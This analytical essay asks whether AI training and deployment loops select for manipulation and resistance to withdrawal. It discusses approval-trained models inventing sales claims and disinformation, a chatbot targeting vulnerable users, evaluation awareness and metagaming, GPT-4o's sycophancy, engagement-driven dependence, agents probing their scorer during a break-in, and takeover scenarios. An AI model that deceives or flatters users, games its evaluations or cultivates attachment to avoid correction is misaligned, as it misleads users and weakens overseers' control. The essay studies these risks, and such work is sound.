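A model that had gained nothing would win 50% of contests. Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric, such as attacks on the "radical progressive left", also rose in the campaign statements, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

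Some of these changes are very small. In the test set of 1,024 products, Qwen's false sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is harder to attribute to chance. El and Zou ran the check three times, but that measures only how much the checker's results vary, not how much they would vary if the model were trained again. Their abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods, and its election figures come from two different models.

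Success and deception did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts won more readers while becoming more accurate. When El and Zou trained Qwen on the audience's choices alone, its false product claims rose by more than half, yet it won almost exactly 50% of its sales contests. They repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies. Populism and false product claims still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

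The audience's preferences carried over to real people in the one case that El and Zou tested. Human participants chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This doesn't show that the false claims caused their preference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured AI's influence on real participants' decisions about public policy, finance and health in three countries, but it did not train models on their reactions.

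One false pitch advertised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", though the original description did not say what the case was made of. Inventing this detail does not require an understanding of the buyer. Specific details make a pitch more appealing, and the simulated buyers did not see the original description, so they had no reason to penalize an invented detail. El and Zou note that real customers might recognize such inventions and punish them. Text feedback, which trained the models to predict what the audience was thinking, raised the average win rate by less than one percentage point over training on choices alone, so better predictions of the audience's thinking seem to have contributed little to these gains.

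### When the model starts to recognise the test

Approval training encourages a model to respond to users. Other kinds of training seem to make models attend to the process that scores them, which is closer to strategic awareness. Researchers call a model evaluation-aware if it distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and they often measure this by how often its output states that it is being tested.

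In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that such statements became more common during reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes the increase as large in an experimental run meant only to improve capabilities. That run included no training against scheming, so the increase was not a reaction to punishment for scheming.

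The forum post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple setting in which a model could follow either a direct instruction or a hint about what would earn a reward. The model increasingly favoured the hint as capability training went on. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task. It considers metagaming harmless in itself but necessary for evading monitoring, and warns that a model may keep doing it without writing it down.

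The manipulative chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment had habits suited to users like those it met in training. A model that reasons about how it is scored might adapt to a test that no earlier version had faced. This matters for the outer-loop argument because it could remove one of the limits on blind selection. The evidence that models do this is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite the finding by Apollo and OpenAI that reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour less likely, so some of the apparent benefit of safety training may come from recognising tests. They also cite a 2026 study of open models that found such reasoning had little effect on behaviour.

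### What the models already had from text

Neither approval experiment shows a loop finding manipulation for a system that knew nothing about it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, says that language models learn strategies of deception and concealment from their training data. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) suggests sales pitches and exaggerated claims as likely sources, and reports some deception in negotiations even under neutral instructions. Llama's training text presumably included many examples of people reassuring gamblers and salespeople inventing details before anyone rewarded it for doing either. Krueger and colleagues could attribute the change in their learners to the added loop because the learners had no such background.

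One of Williams and colleagues' variations partly separates what the feedback loop taught the model from what it could already do. The user profiles gave susceptible users a fondness for red, such as a lucky red armband, and the others a fondness for blue. Ordinary text doesn't link red armbands with gullibility, so the model could have learned the link only from the ratings. It learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles described the susceptible users as gullible, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people it could see were vulnerable. In this experiment, then, the model learned whom to target from the loop, but it could already write the kind of text that pleased them, such as describing a theft as a temporary loan.

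A better test would compare a language model trained on ordinary text with one trained on the same text minus everything about persuasion, deception and power. Researchers would check that the filtered model could not, for example, explain why a salesperson might lie. They would then give both models the same approval training, and give copies of both the same amount of training with shuffled ratings, which removes the selection. If the filtered model came to mislead users with real ratings but not with shuffled ones, the approval training would have produced the strategy. If only the ordinary model did so, the training would have selected among behaviours learned from the text.

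The filtering would be difficult because deception and power appear throughout novels, history and the news, and a model trained without them might hardly be able to talk to people. A negative result would also be ambiguous, because selection cannot spread a behaviour that never appears, and a model trained on filtered data might just need more rounds to produce its first successful lie.

The researchers could test whether either model had become a planner by changing the situation after training. They might tell the model that ratings from people who like red no longer counted, and see whether it immediately stopped flattering them. A model that planned for approval should stop, while one with a trained habit should continue until further training removed the habit.

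Nobody seems to have published the experiment with filtered text. The closest work from 2026 follows one family of models through training. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 models from several stages of training, so researchers can compare a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with versions trained further with example answers, preferences and reinforcement learning.

Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness inside these models as well as in their answers. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, and used that difference to sort real conversations from test questions. The sorting worked to some extent in the base models, improved after training on example answers, and then stayed about the same. It may depend partly on style, because test questions don't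 read like ordinary conversation. Even so, some of the distinction was present before the models were rewarded for anything. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found that evaluation awareness increases with model size, so the training loop is not its only source.

What the models wrote is harder to measure. For the larger Olmo 3 model, a judge scoring answers from 0 to 3 found some hint of evaluation awareness in 0.9% of the base model's answers, 3.4% after training on example answers and 6.1% in the final reasoning version, but almost all of the increase was in weak or ambiguous hints. When Heidari and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead, the judge found some hint in well over half of the answers from every version after the base model. Both scales show a rise after the first stage of further training, but the absolute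 figures depend so much on the scale that they mean little.

*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) starts from a comparison that comes closer to isolating a loop. Olmo 3.1 had the same base model and training data as Olmo 3, with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. But the model could already, to some extent, tell tests from conversations when those extra weeks began.

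## Deployed systems: product tests, user demand and AI-assisted development

Williams and colleagues had to simulate their users, but OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to ChatGPT partly on clicks from real ones. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time. The update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then published a short explanation and, a few days later, a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Together they describe in unusual detail how a large company runs its outer loops.

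### The April 2025 update

OpenAI builds each ChatGPT update from many small changes. Staff test the changes separately, combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate it for launch. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users, and the company decides how much weight each signal gets.

The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, changed how the model learned from user feedback, used its memory of a user and took in recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

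Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal, but 2 points higher on signals that reflect users' approval. If approval has 15% of the total weight, the flattering reply ends up 0.55 points behind (0.15 × 2 − 0.85 × 1). At 30% it is 0.1 behind, but at 45% it is 0.35 ahead, and training begins to favour flattery. Three changes that each moved 15% of the total weight to approval could therefore pass separate tests but fail in combination.

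The checks before launch did not catch the update's sycophancy. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, based on their clicks, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

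OpenAI gave these numbers more weight than a few testers' sense that something was off, and launched the update. A product test can expose a fault in a training signal only if it measures something other than what the signal rewards. The new reward signal favoured replies that users approved of, and the A/B test largely measured that same approval, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in the training.

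The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, staff changed its system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This fits Carlsmith's point that failures are easier to correct when a system does not seek power. GPT-4o did not resist correction, and the company reversed the change in less than a week. It helped that the change was sudden, because users could compare the model with the one they had talked to a few days earlier. If the same shift had come in twenty small steps, with staff testing each version only against the one before, there would have been no such contrast.

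It remains unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI reported no training run without it and had also changed memory and data at the same time.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. In its shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should penalise flattery that pleases users at first but later annoys them. But it also lengthens the period over which the company selects models, and in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, a longer period could reveal an incentive to shape later conditions. For example, selecting for long-term satisfaction could reward a chatbot for making users dependent on it, because dependent users may report being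 satisfied for years.

### Chai's engagement experiments

Chai Research had measured longer-term effects two years earlier. Its app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, and the company says millions of people use it every day. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's attempts to make users talk for longer and come back more often.

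They started with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then trained a much smaller reward model on records of past conversations to predict how users would react to a reply. This mostly required no ratings. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and as unsatisfactory if the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. From then on, without further changes to GPT-J's parameters, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

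In the main retention test, Chai gave separate groups of new users one of three reward models, or none, and followed them for 30 days. These are the changes relative to the group without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
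| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention, so a company that watched only conversation length would have picked the wrong one for its own purposes. None of the reward models predicted anything beyond the next few messages. The effect on retention a month later influenced the choice only because Chai compared the groups, just as the outer loop in the simulations responded to results that had no effect on the learners' own training.

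Because the company ran controlled comparisons, these results are good evidence that selecting among replies can bring people back. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The gains are relative, so a 30% improvement could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13%, or from 40% to 52%. According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the main experiments is 54%, which includes the benefit of switching to a better chatbot. A few results in the published text still have an X instead of a number.

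Irvine and colleagues did not investigate what the winning replies had in common or whether they left users better off. The replies may just have been better written. Retention could rise by the same amount whether the process gave people what they want, by selecting more entertaining replies, or selected replies that made it awkward to leave. In the second case, the process would be gaining influence in the way the outer-loop argument predicts.

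Choosing one reply out of four supplies at most 2 bits of information, but the app did this for every message. Conversations were about 14% longer with 16 candidates than with four, but 16 took four times as much computation. In a separate test, users who had to wait an extra second talked about 3% less. Chai stayed with four candidates and planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, which would pass on whatever had kept people talking to one version to the next.

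### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested on social media. Some had built their workflows around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and that OpenAI would consider how much people used it when deciding how long to keep it. Within a week GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, and OpenAI was making GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

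These events closely resemble the story of the imaginary chatbot. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly for users' approval, some users became attached to it, and their attachment made it harder to withdraw. None of this required the model to represent its own withdrawal.

A simpler explanation of OpenAI's reversal is that paying customers complained and the company gave them what they wanted. Coca-Cola did the same in 1985, when it replaced its recipe, received many complaints and brought the old drink back after 79 days. Customer demand is enough to explain both decisions, without supposing that the product acted to preserve itself. Selection could at most explain the demand, if training and testing for approval had made GPT-4o a model that people would miss.

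The demand may have had other causes. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for over a year, so it had many users, and people often resent losing a familiar tool without notice. Users were not asking for the flattering April version, since OpenAI had withdrawn it more than three months earlier.

With one withdrawal and no comparison group, nobody can separate these causes. OpenAI could have given some users a cooler version of GPT-4o for several months and then withdrawn both versions at once. If warmth was the cause, more users of the warmer version would have complained or cancelled. Public protests are also a poor guide to how most users felt, because people who do not mind a change rarely post about it.

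Whatever its cause, the protection did not last. Users protested again in February 2026, but OpenAI had said that usage would decide, and by then usage had collapsed, so the company went ahead with retiring GPT-4o. The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's appeal, because GPT-5 had become the default and people with free accounts could no longer choose GPT-4o.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that feedback from people who preferred the model's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Staff carried the trait over deliberately, much as breeders select for traits in domesticated animals. Users' attachment to GPT-4o therefore affected later models, even though those models did not inherit its parameters directly and their developers could have left the trait out.

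### Family trees on Hugging Face

Once a company publishes a model's parameters, people outside the company can make new models from it. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, records which models people have made from which others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to study family trees among the 1.86 million models on the site. One tree begins with a model in IBM's Granite series and contains 146 models derived from it. Eighteen of these were made directly from the Granite model, and people made further models from only two of those eighteen.

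The researchers treated the text describing a model, such as its licence, languages, task and tags, as a stand-in for DNA. Related models had more similar descriptions than randomly chosen models, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would differ from the parent in its own way. Suppose that each offspring either keeps the parent's value for some trait or, with probability p, switches to one particular new value. It matches its parent with probability 1 − p. Two siblings match if both switched or neither did, which has a probability of

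p² + (1 − p)²

This is greater than 1 − p only if p is more than a half, so siblings can be more alike than parent and offspring on this trait only if most of them make the same change.

Few traits change so often. About 15% of offspring have a different licence from their parent, and 23% a different task. Most of the similarity between siblings probably comes from the rest of the description. Some of the similarity may be automatic, because a fine-tuned model usually carries a tag naming its parent, so siblings share that tag.

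When licences do change, they mostly change in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues found a ranking of the 20 most common licences that accounts for 84% of the changes. If the changes were random, no ranking could account for many more than half. Offspring tend to move from commercial and restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts some uses and requires developers to pass on its terms with any modified version, but offspring that drop this licence most often switch to one with no such restrictions.

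Documentation also shrinks from one generation to the next. A derived model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have descriptions marked as automatically generated. Lists of supported languages get shorter too, and English increasingly dominates them.

Variation in these family trees is therefore largely deliberate. Developers choose a licence that suits them, or a language their customers speak. But probably none of them meant to make documentation thinner across open models. Many just accepted the template that their software filled in, and the trend resulted from many small decisions.

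Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving under pressure from markets and developers' habits. Their data on traits, however, mostly concern the Price equation's term for changes between parent and offspring. Consistent changes of this kind do not show selection, in which some kinds of model leave more descendants than others. Researchers could test for selection by comparing how many descendants similar models with different licences have.

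The study also examines labels and documentation rather than behaviour. Fine-tuning often leaves much of a model's behaviour intact, so fine-tuned models probably inherit flattery from their parent models, but confirming this would require testing the models.

### AI systems inside the outer loop

People chose the reward signals at OpenAI and the reward models at Chai, but AI systems now do a growing share of this work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figures use a 0-to-5 scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that an AI "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3 it does large pieces of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached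 at least level 3, and none had reached level 5, where no human is involved.

Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and other documents. Claude analysed how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If that model tended to overrate AI's contribution, the index would be too high.

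Automated systems do much of the checking as well. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. Raj reports that one monitor examined every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them went to a person.

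METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has produced a newer and more independent estimate. Its researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. AI mostly assisted researchers rather than working by itself.

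Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The two findings are compatible. On Anthropic's benchmark index, METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, which is more than 1.5 times but less than double.

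METR's range also includes much higher values. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic denied that it had crossed its threshold for acceleration, and Mowshowitz disputed this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

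METR compared Anthropic with its own past because it had no comparable company working without Claude. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates little weight because employees had not thought about them carefully and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company.

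Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

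Faster development would give outer loops more rounds of selection in the same time, but some harms would take just as long to appear. A company can test a new version within days, but it needs months to find out whether users have become dependent on it. If it builds ten versions in those months instead of five, it will have made twice as many choices before it learns whether the first version had this effect. More AI assistance could also shorten the delay, for example by checking conversations for flattery that human testers would miss, if someone asks for that check.

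AI systems inside the loop could also bring it an understanding that the imaginary chatbot lacks. Some trained systems already have relevant awareness. METR's separate investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face found that the OpenAI agents responsible had reasoned about how their evaluation scored them, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. If developers used agents like these to test and grade candidate models, selection could favour traits that the graders had worked out in advance, including some that no earlier round had rewarded.

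## Whether to attribute awareness to the whole process

An AI agent that grades candidate models at a company is one part of a process that also includes managers, engineers, automatic tests and the habits of millions of customers. If this process keeps producing chatbots that are hard to withdraw, one might say that the process as a whole knows what it is doing, even if nobody in it does. Carlsmith's definition allows this, because he accepts that a planner may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans.

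### Carlsmith's questions put to a process

A planner passes his rough test if it can say, about as well as a person, what extra computing power would do for it and whether it could stop people from switching it off, and if it uses those answers when it plans.

Gradient descent alone does not have strategic awareness. The training software holds parameters, examples and error calculations, none of which describes computers, the people who own them or an off switch. Twice the computing power would let the software run more steps, but it cannot predict the effects in advance. Carlsmith says that a ball rolling down a hill is not an agentic planner, and gradient descent is similar, since it moves the parameters a little way downhill on a measure of error. The trained model may be able to represent these things and predict such effects, but then any awareness belongs to the model.

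An A/B testing pipeline that automatically releases the version with the highest retention also fails the test, even though it measures what people do. Suppose one version asks its users to protest if the company ever withdraws it. The pipeline would measure whether this raised retention, but it could not measure whether protests would prevent a withdrawal unless the company kept trying to withdraw versions and scored them by which ones survived. The pipeline measures a behaviour's effect by letting it happen many times, whereas the test requires predicting the effect beforehand.

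A firm easily passes the test for strategic awareness. Its finance staff can estimate what it would do with twice the computing power, and its lawyers can advise whether it would win a challenge to an order to withdraw a product. Managers use these answers to decide how many chips to rent and which politicians to lobby. The forecasts may be poor, as when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its menu and put it back within days, but the test requires only about as much accuracy as a person has.

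However, a firm can understand power in general without understanding what is bringing it power in a particular case. The managers of the imaginary chatbot company might answer both questions well without knowing that the chatbot's sad goodbyes keep users from leaving. Their awareness would then explain the lobbying budget but not the goodbyes.

Carlsmith also excludes firms, because he counts groups in which people play a central part as human agents. He accepts that the most powerful human actors have been groups, not individuals. But human abilities limit these groups and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a corporation without people. A firm is therefore strategically aware by his test but falls outside his argument, which concerns AI systems.

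A firm whose researchers include AI systems passes for the same reasons, but it is unclear whether it still counts as human. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, by the company's own ratings, and Carlsmith gives no threshold for that. His example of a chief executive's planning split among specialised systems is a better guide than a percentage. He notes that people could do some of the sub-tasks, such as judging whether a plan is legal, and that this could be a useful check on the whole system. But if a person's contribution does not meaningfully constrain what the system does, he adds, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI supplies it.

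Suppose that AI agents propose a hundred new versions of the chatbot, grade them and send the best three to a manager, who has two minutes and always picks the one at the top. The same versions would reach the public without the manager, although someone reading the staff list would think humans ran the process. Another manager might reject one proposal in five for reasons that the agents then have to take into account. She would be steering the process even though she does only a tiny part of the work.

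Carlsmith lists combinations of modules that engineers design to plan, and also the possibility that modules could interact in ways nobody anticipated and produce agent-like behaviour. He puts more weight on the usefulness of planning as a reason to expect planners. An undesigned combination would pass his test only if the part that holds the relevant knowledge influenced the part that decides. This can happen in a company when someone from customer support mentions to a product manager over lunch that users are sending distressed messages. It is much harder to see how it would happen across a market of rival firms.

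### Processes that outlast their participants

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks some dangers are easier to see if one stops looking for the agent responsible. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* introduces the idea with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave.

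His main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI software that does managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another and sell people many cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

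Critch then changes the details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The outcome is the same each time because competition rewards whoever produces faster. He describes that competition as a control loop, a feedback mechanism that keeps a process on course when something disturbs it. Someone who explained the disaster agent by agent would recommend giving every company and AI system a strong preference for keeping people in control. Someone who attributed it to competition would recommend reducing the pressure to produce and helping companies cooperate more. Critch considers both explanations correct and both remedies necessary.

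Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote under the name tkgilbert that one should look more at a market's structure than at what particular firms might do. Structure here includes whether the market has monopolies, unions or regulators that industry has captured.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Citizens steer the systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI replaced most workers, officials and soldiers, every government could end up in a similar position.

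Nobody has to intend this loss of influence. Companies that build AI already have reasons to oppose some regulation, states have reasons to race one another, and some people who value their relationships with chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma attached to them. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss could happen without any deliberate, or even agentic, action by AI systems. Each system might meet its specification exactly while society as a whole moved away from what people want. The taxonomy *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents, with no one agent causing a single defining event.

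These accounts rest on stories and historical comparisons, and nobody has measured the process they describe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A collapse in wages or public order might well interrupt it. A critic of the production web also asked why a fully automated firm that really served its shareholders would not compete as well as other firms, and when it would start to use its resources against the shareholders' interests. Carlsmith disagrees with Critch's emphasis on many interacting parties for a related reason. He would feel much better about the overall situation if developers could reliably make one system do what its designers intend.

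Critch and Kulveit's group make a serious case for looking for danger in the process, but neither claims that the process understands anything. Critch considers treating these processes as agents and decides that it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to do it anyway, he informally defines such an agent as a process that cuts across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out and tends to keep going when someone interferes with one of them. Both conditions concern persistence, and a river also tends to keep flowing when someone blocks part of it, so separating persistence from pursuit of a goal requires a further test.

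### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit passes this test, because it would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe fails it, even though it blocks the water very well, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

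They illustrate this with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and the mouse has enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. If it keeps going right, the cheese was not its reason for doing so.

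Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because its parameters no longer change. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

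The outer loops do much better on this test than on Carlsmith's. If users began to find the sad goodbyes creepy, retention would fall and the A/B pipeline would release a different version, so the pipeline counts as an agent that pursues retention. The released chatbot on its own would keep saying sad goodbyes, unless it was a model that would change its manner after reading that they now drove people away. Many language models can adapt this way even with fixed parameters, so the verdict on a frozen policy does not apply to all of them.

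By the same test, the pipeline influences retention in a goal-directed way but makes the chatbot hard to withdraw only incidentally. Suppose users' attachment could no longer prevent a withdrawal, perhaps because a new law let regulators remove any product overnight, but users kept coming back as before. The pipeline would keep choosing the same versions. Deployment selection might eventually respond, but only after regulators had withdrawn enough products for the surviving products to differ from the withdrawn ones.

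People's reactions can also affect a system's behaviour in ways that are easy to miss. To stop a recommender from changing its users' opinions, some researchers proposed scoring it on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people came to react differently to what the recommender showed them, the next user model would be different and the recommender would adapt to it. The influence the designers wanted to remove would return through the process that produced the score.

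This definition measures adaptation, which can happen entirely after the fact. The mouse learns that the cheese has moved by repeatedly failing to get it, whereas a strategically aware planner can respond to a single warning. A process may therefore meet the definition of agency without having awareness in Carlsmith's sense.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines a similar confusion in biology, between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating evolution itself as one. People do both without noticing the difference. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) gives the example of popular descriptions in which "mother nature" chooses the best traits, alongside descriptions of animals with interests and strategies. Okasha defends treating organisms as agents if their parts work towards the same end, which he calls unity of purpose. He is much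 more doubtful about treating evolution as an agent.

One reason to doubt that the whole process is aware is that selection does not reliably maximise anything. Suppose that pushy chatbots put people off all chatbots. If a share x of chatbots are pushy, each frank one leaves 2 − x copies and each pushy one leaves 2.2 − x. The pushy ones always leave more copies, so they take over, but as they do, the average number of copies, 2 − 0.8x, falls from 2 to 1.2. Nobody who wanted chatbots to flourish would choose this result, nor would the makers of the frank chatbots, and no one's aim explains why the market reaches it. Rival firms lack unity of purpose, though a single firm with a common target may have a good deal of it.

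### What a company knows

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. They say an agent must represent how things are, have aims for how things should be, and act on both. A group can meet these conditions if it has procedures for settling what it thinks and for dealing with contradictions.

Suppose a company's three directors vote on three claims: that the chatbot's sad goodbyes make users attached, that attached users would protest against a withdrawal, and that such protests would stop it. Each director rejects a different claim and accepts the other two. Every claim passes two to one, so the company's official position implies that the goodbyes protect the chatbot from withdrawal through users' protests. No director believes this, because each rejects one of the steps. If staff then base their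 plans on the minutes, the company has a strategic belief that none of its directors holds.

Kirk Ludwig and other philosophers think that statements about what a group believes or does come down to statements about its members and their roles. One could describe this whole case by saying how each director voted and that the staff follow the minutes. List and Pettit agree that a group has no attitudes over and above what its members think and do, but they argue that nobody could work out the company's view by asking the directors for theirs on the same question. That seems right, but it gives little support for attributing beliefs to looser arrangements. Developers, users and regulators together have no minutes, budget or person whose job is to notice contradictions, as a company does.

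American courts have sometimes been more generous in attributing knowledge to companies. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than that by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than the limit, and the bank filed no reports. At the bank's trial, the judge told the jury that it could add up what different employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and someone else knew a third, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1987. Lawyers call this way of combining employees' knowledge the collective knowledge doctrine.

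The doctrine makes sense as a way to stop companies from escaping the law by dividing up information. Its critics object that the offence had to be wilful, and that combining what several innocent people knew does not produce a guilty intention. Some also argue that the court relied on evidence of the bank's indifference to its duties, so the pooled knowledge mattered less to the ruling than the doctrine's name suggests. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government piece together what different employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

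Pooled knowledge is an even weaker basis for strategic awareness. At the chatbot company, an analyst may know that one version has unusually high retention, a support worker may know that its users are grieving over goodbyes, and a lawyer may know that regulators are thinking of banning it. Together, these facts are enough to show that attachment could protect the product. A court might reasonably say that the company knew this, but Carlsmith's test requires a planner to use its knowledge, and the three employees have never spoken to one another, so no one has put the facts together.

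### Two ways to cheat an emissions test

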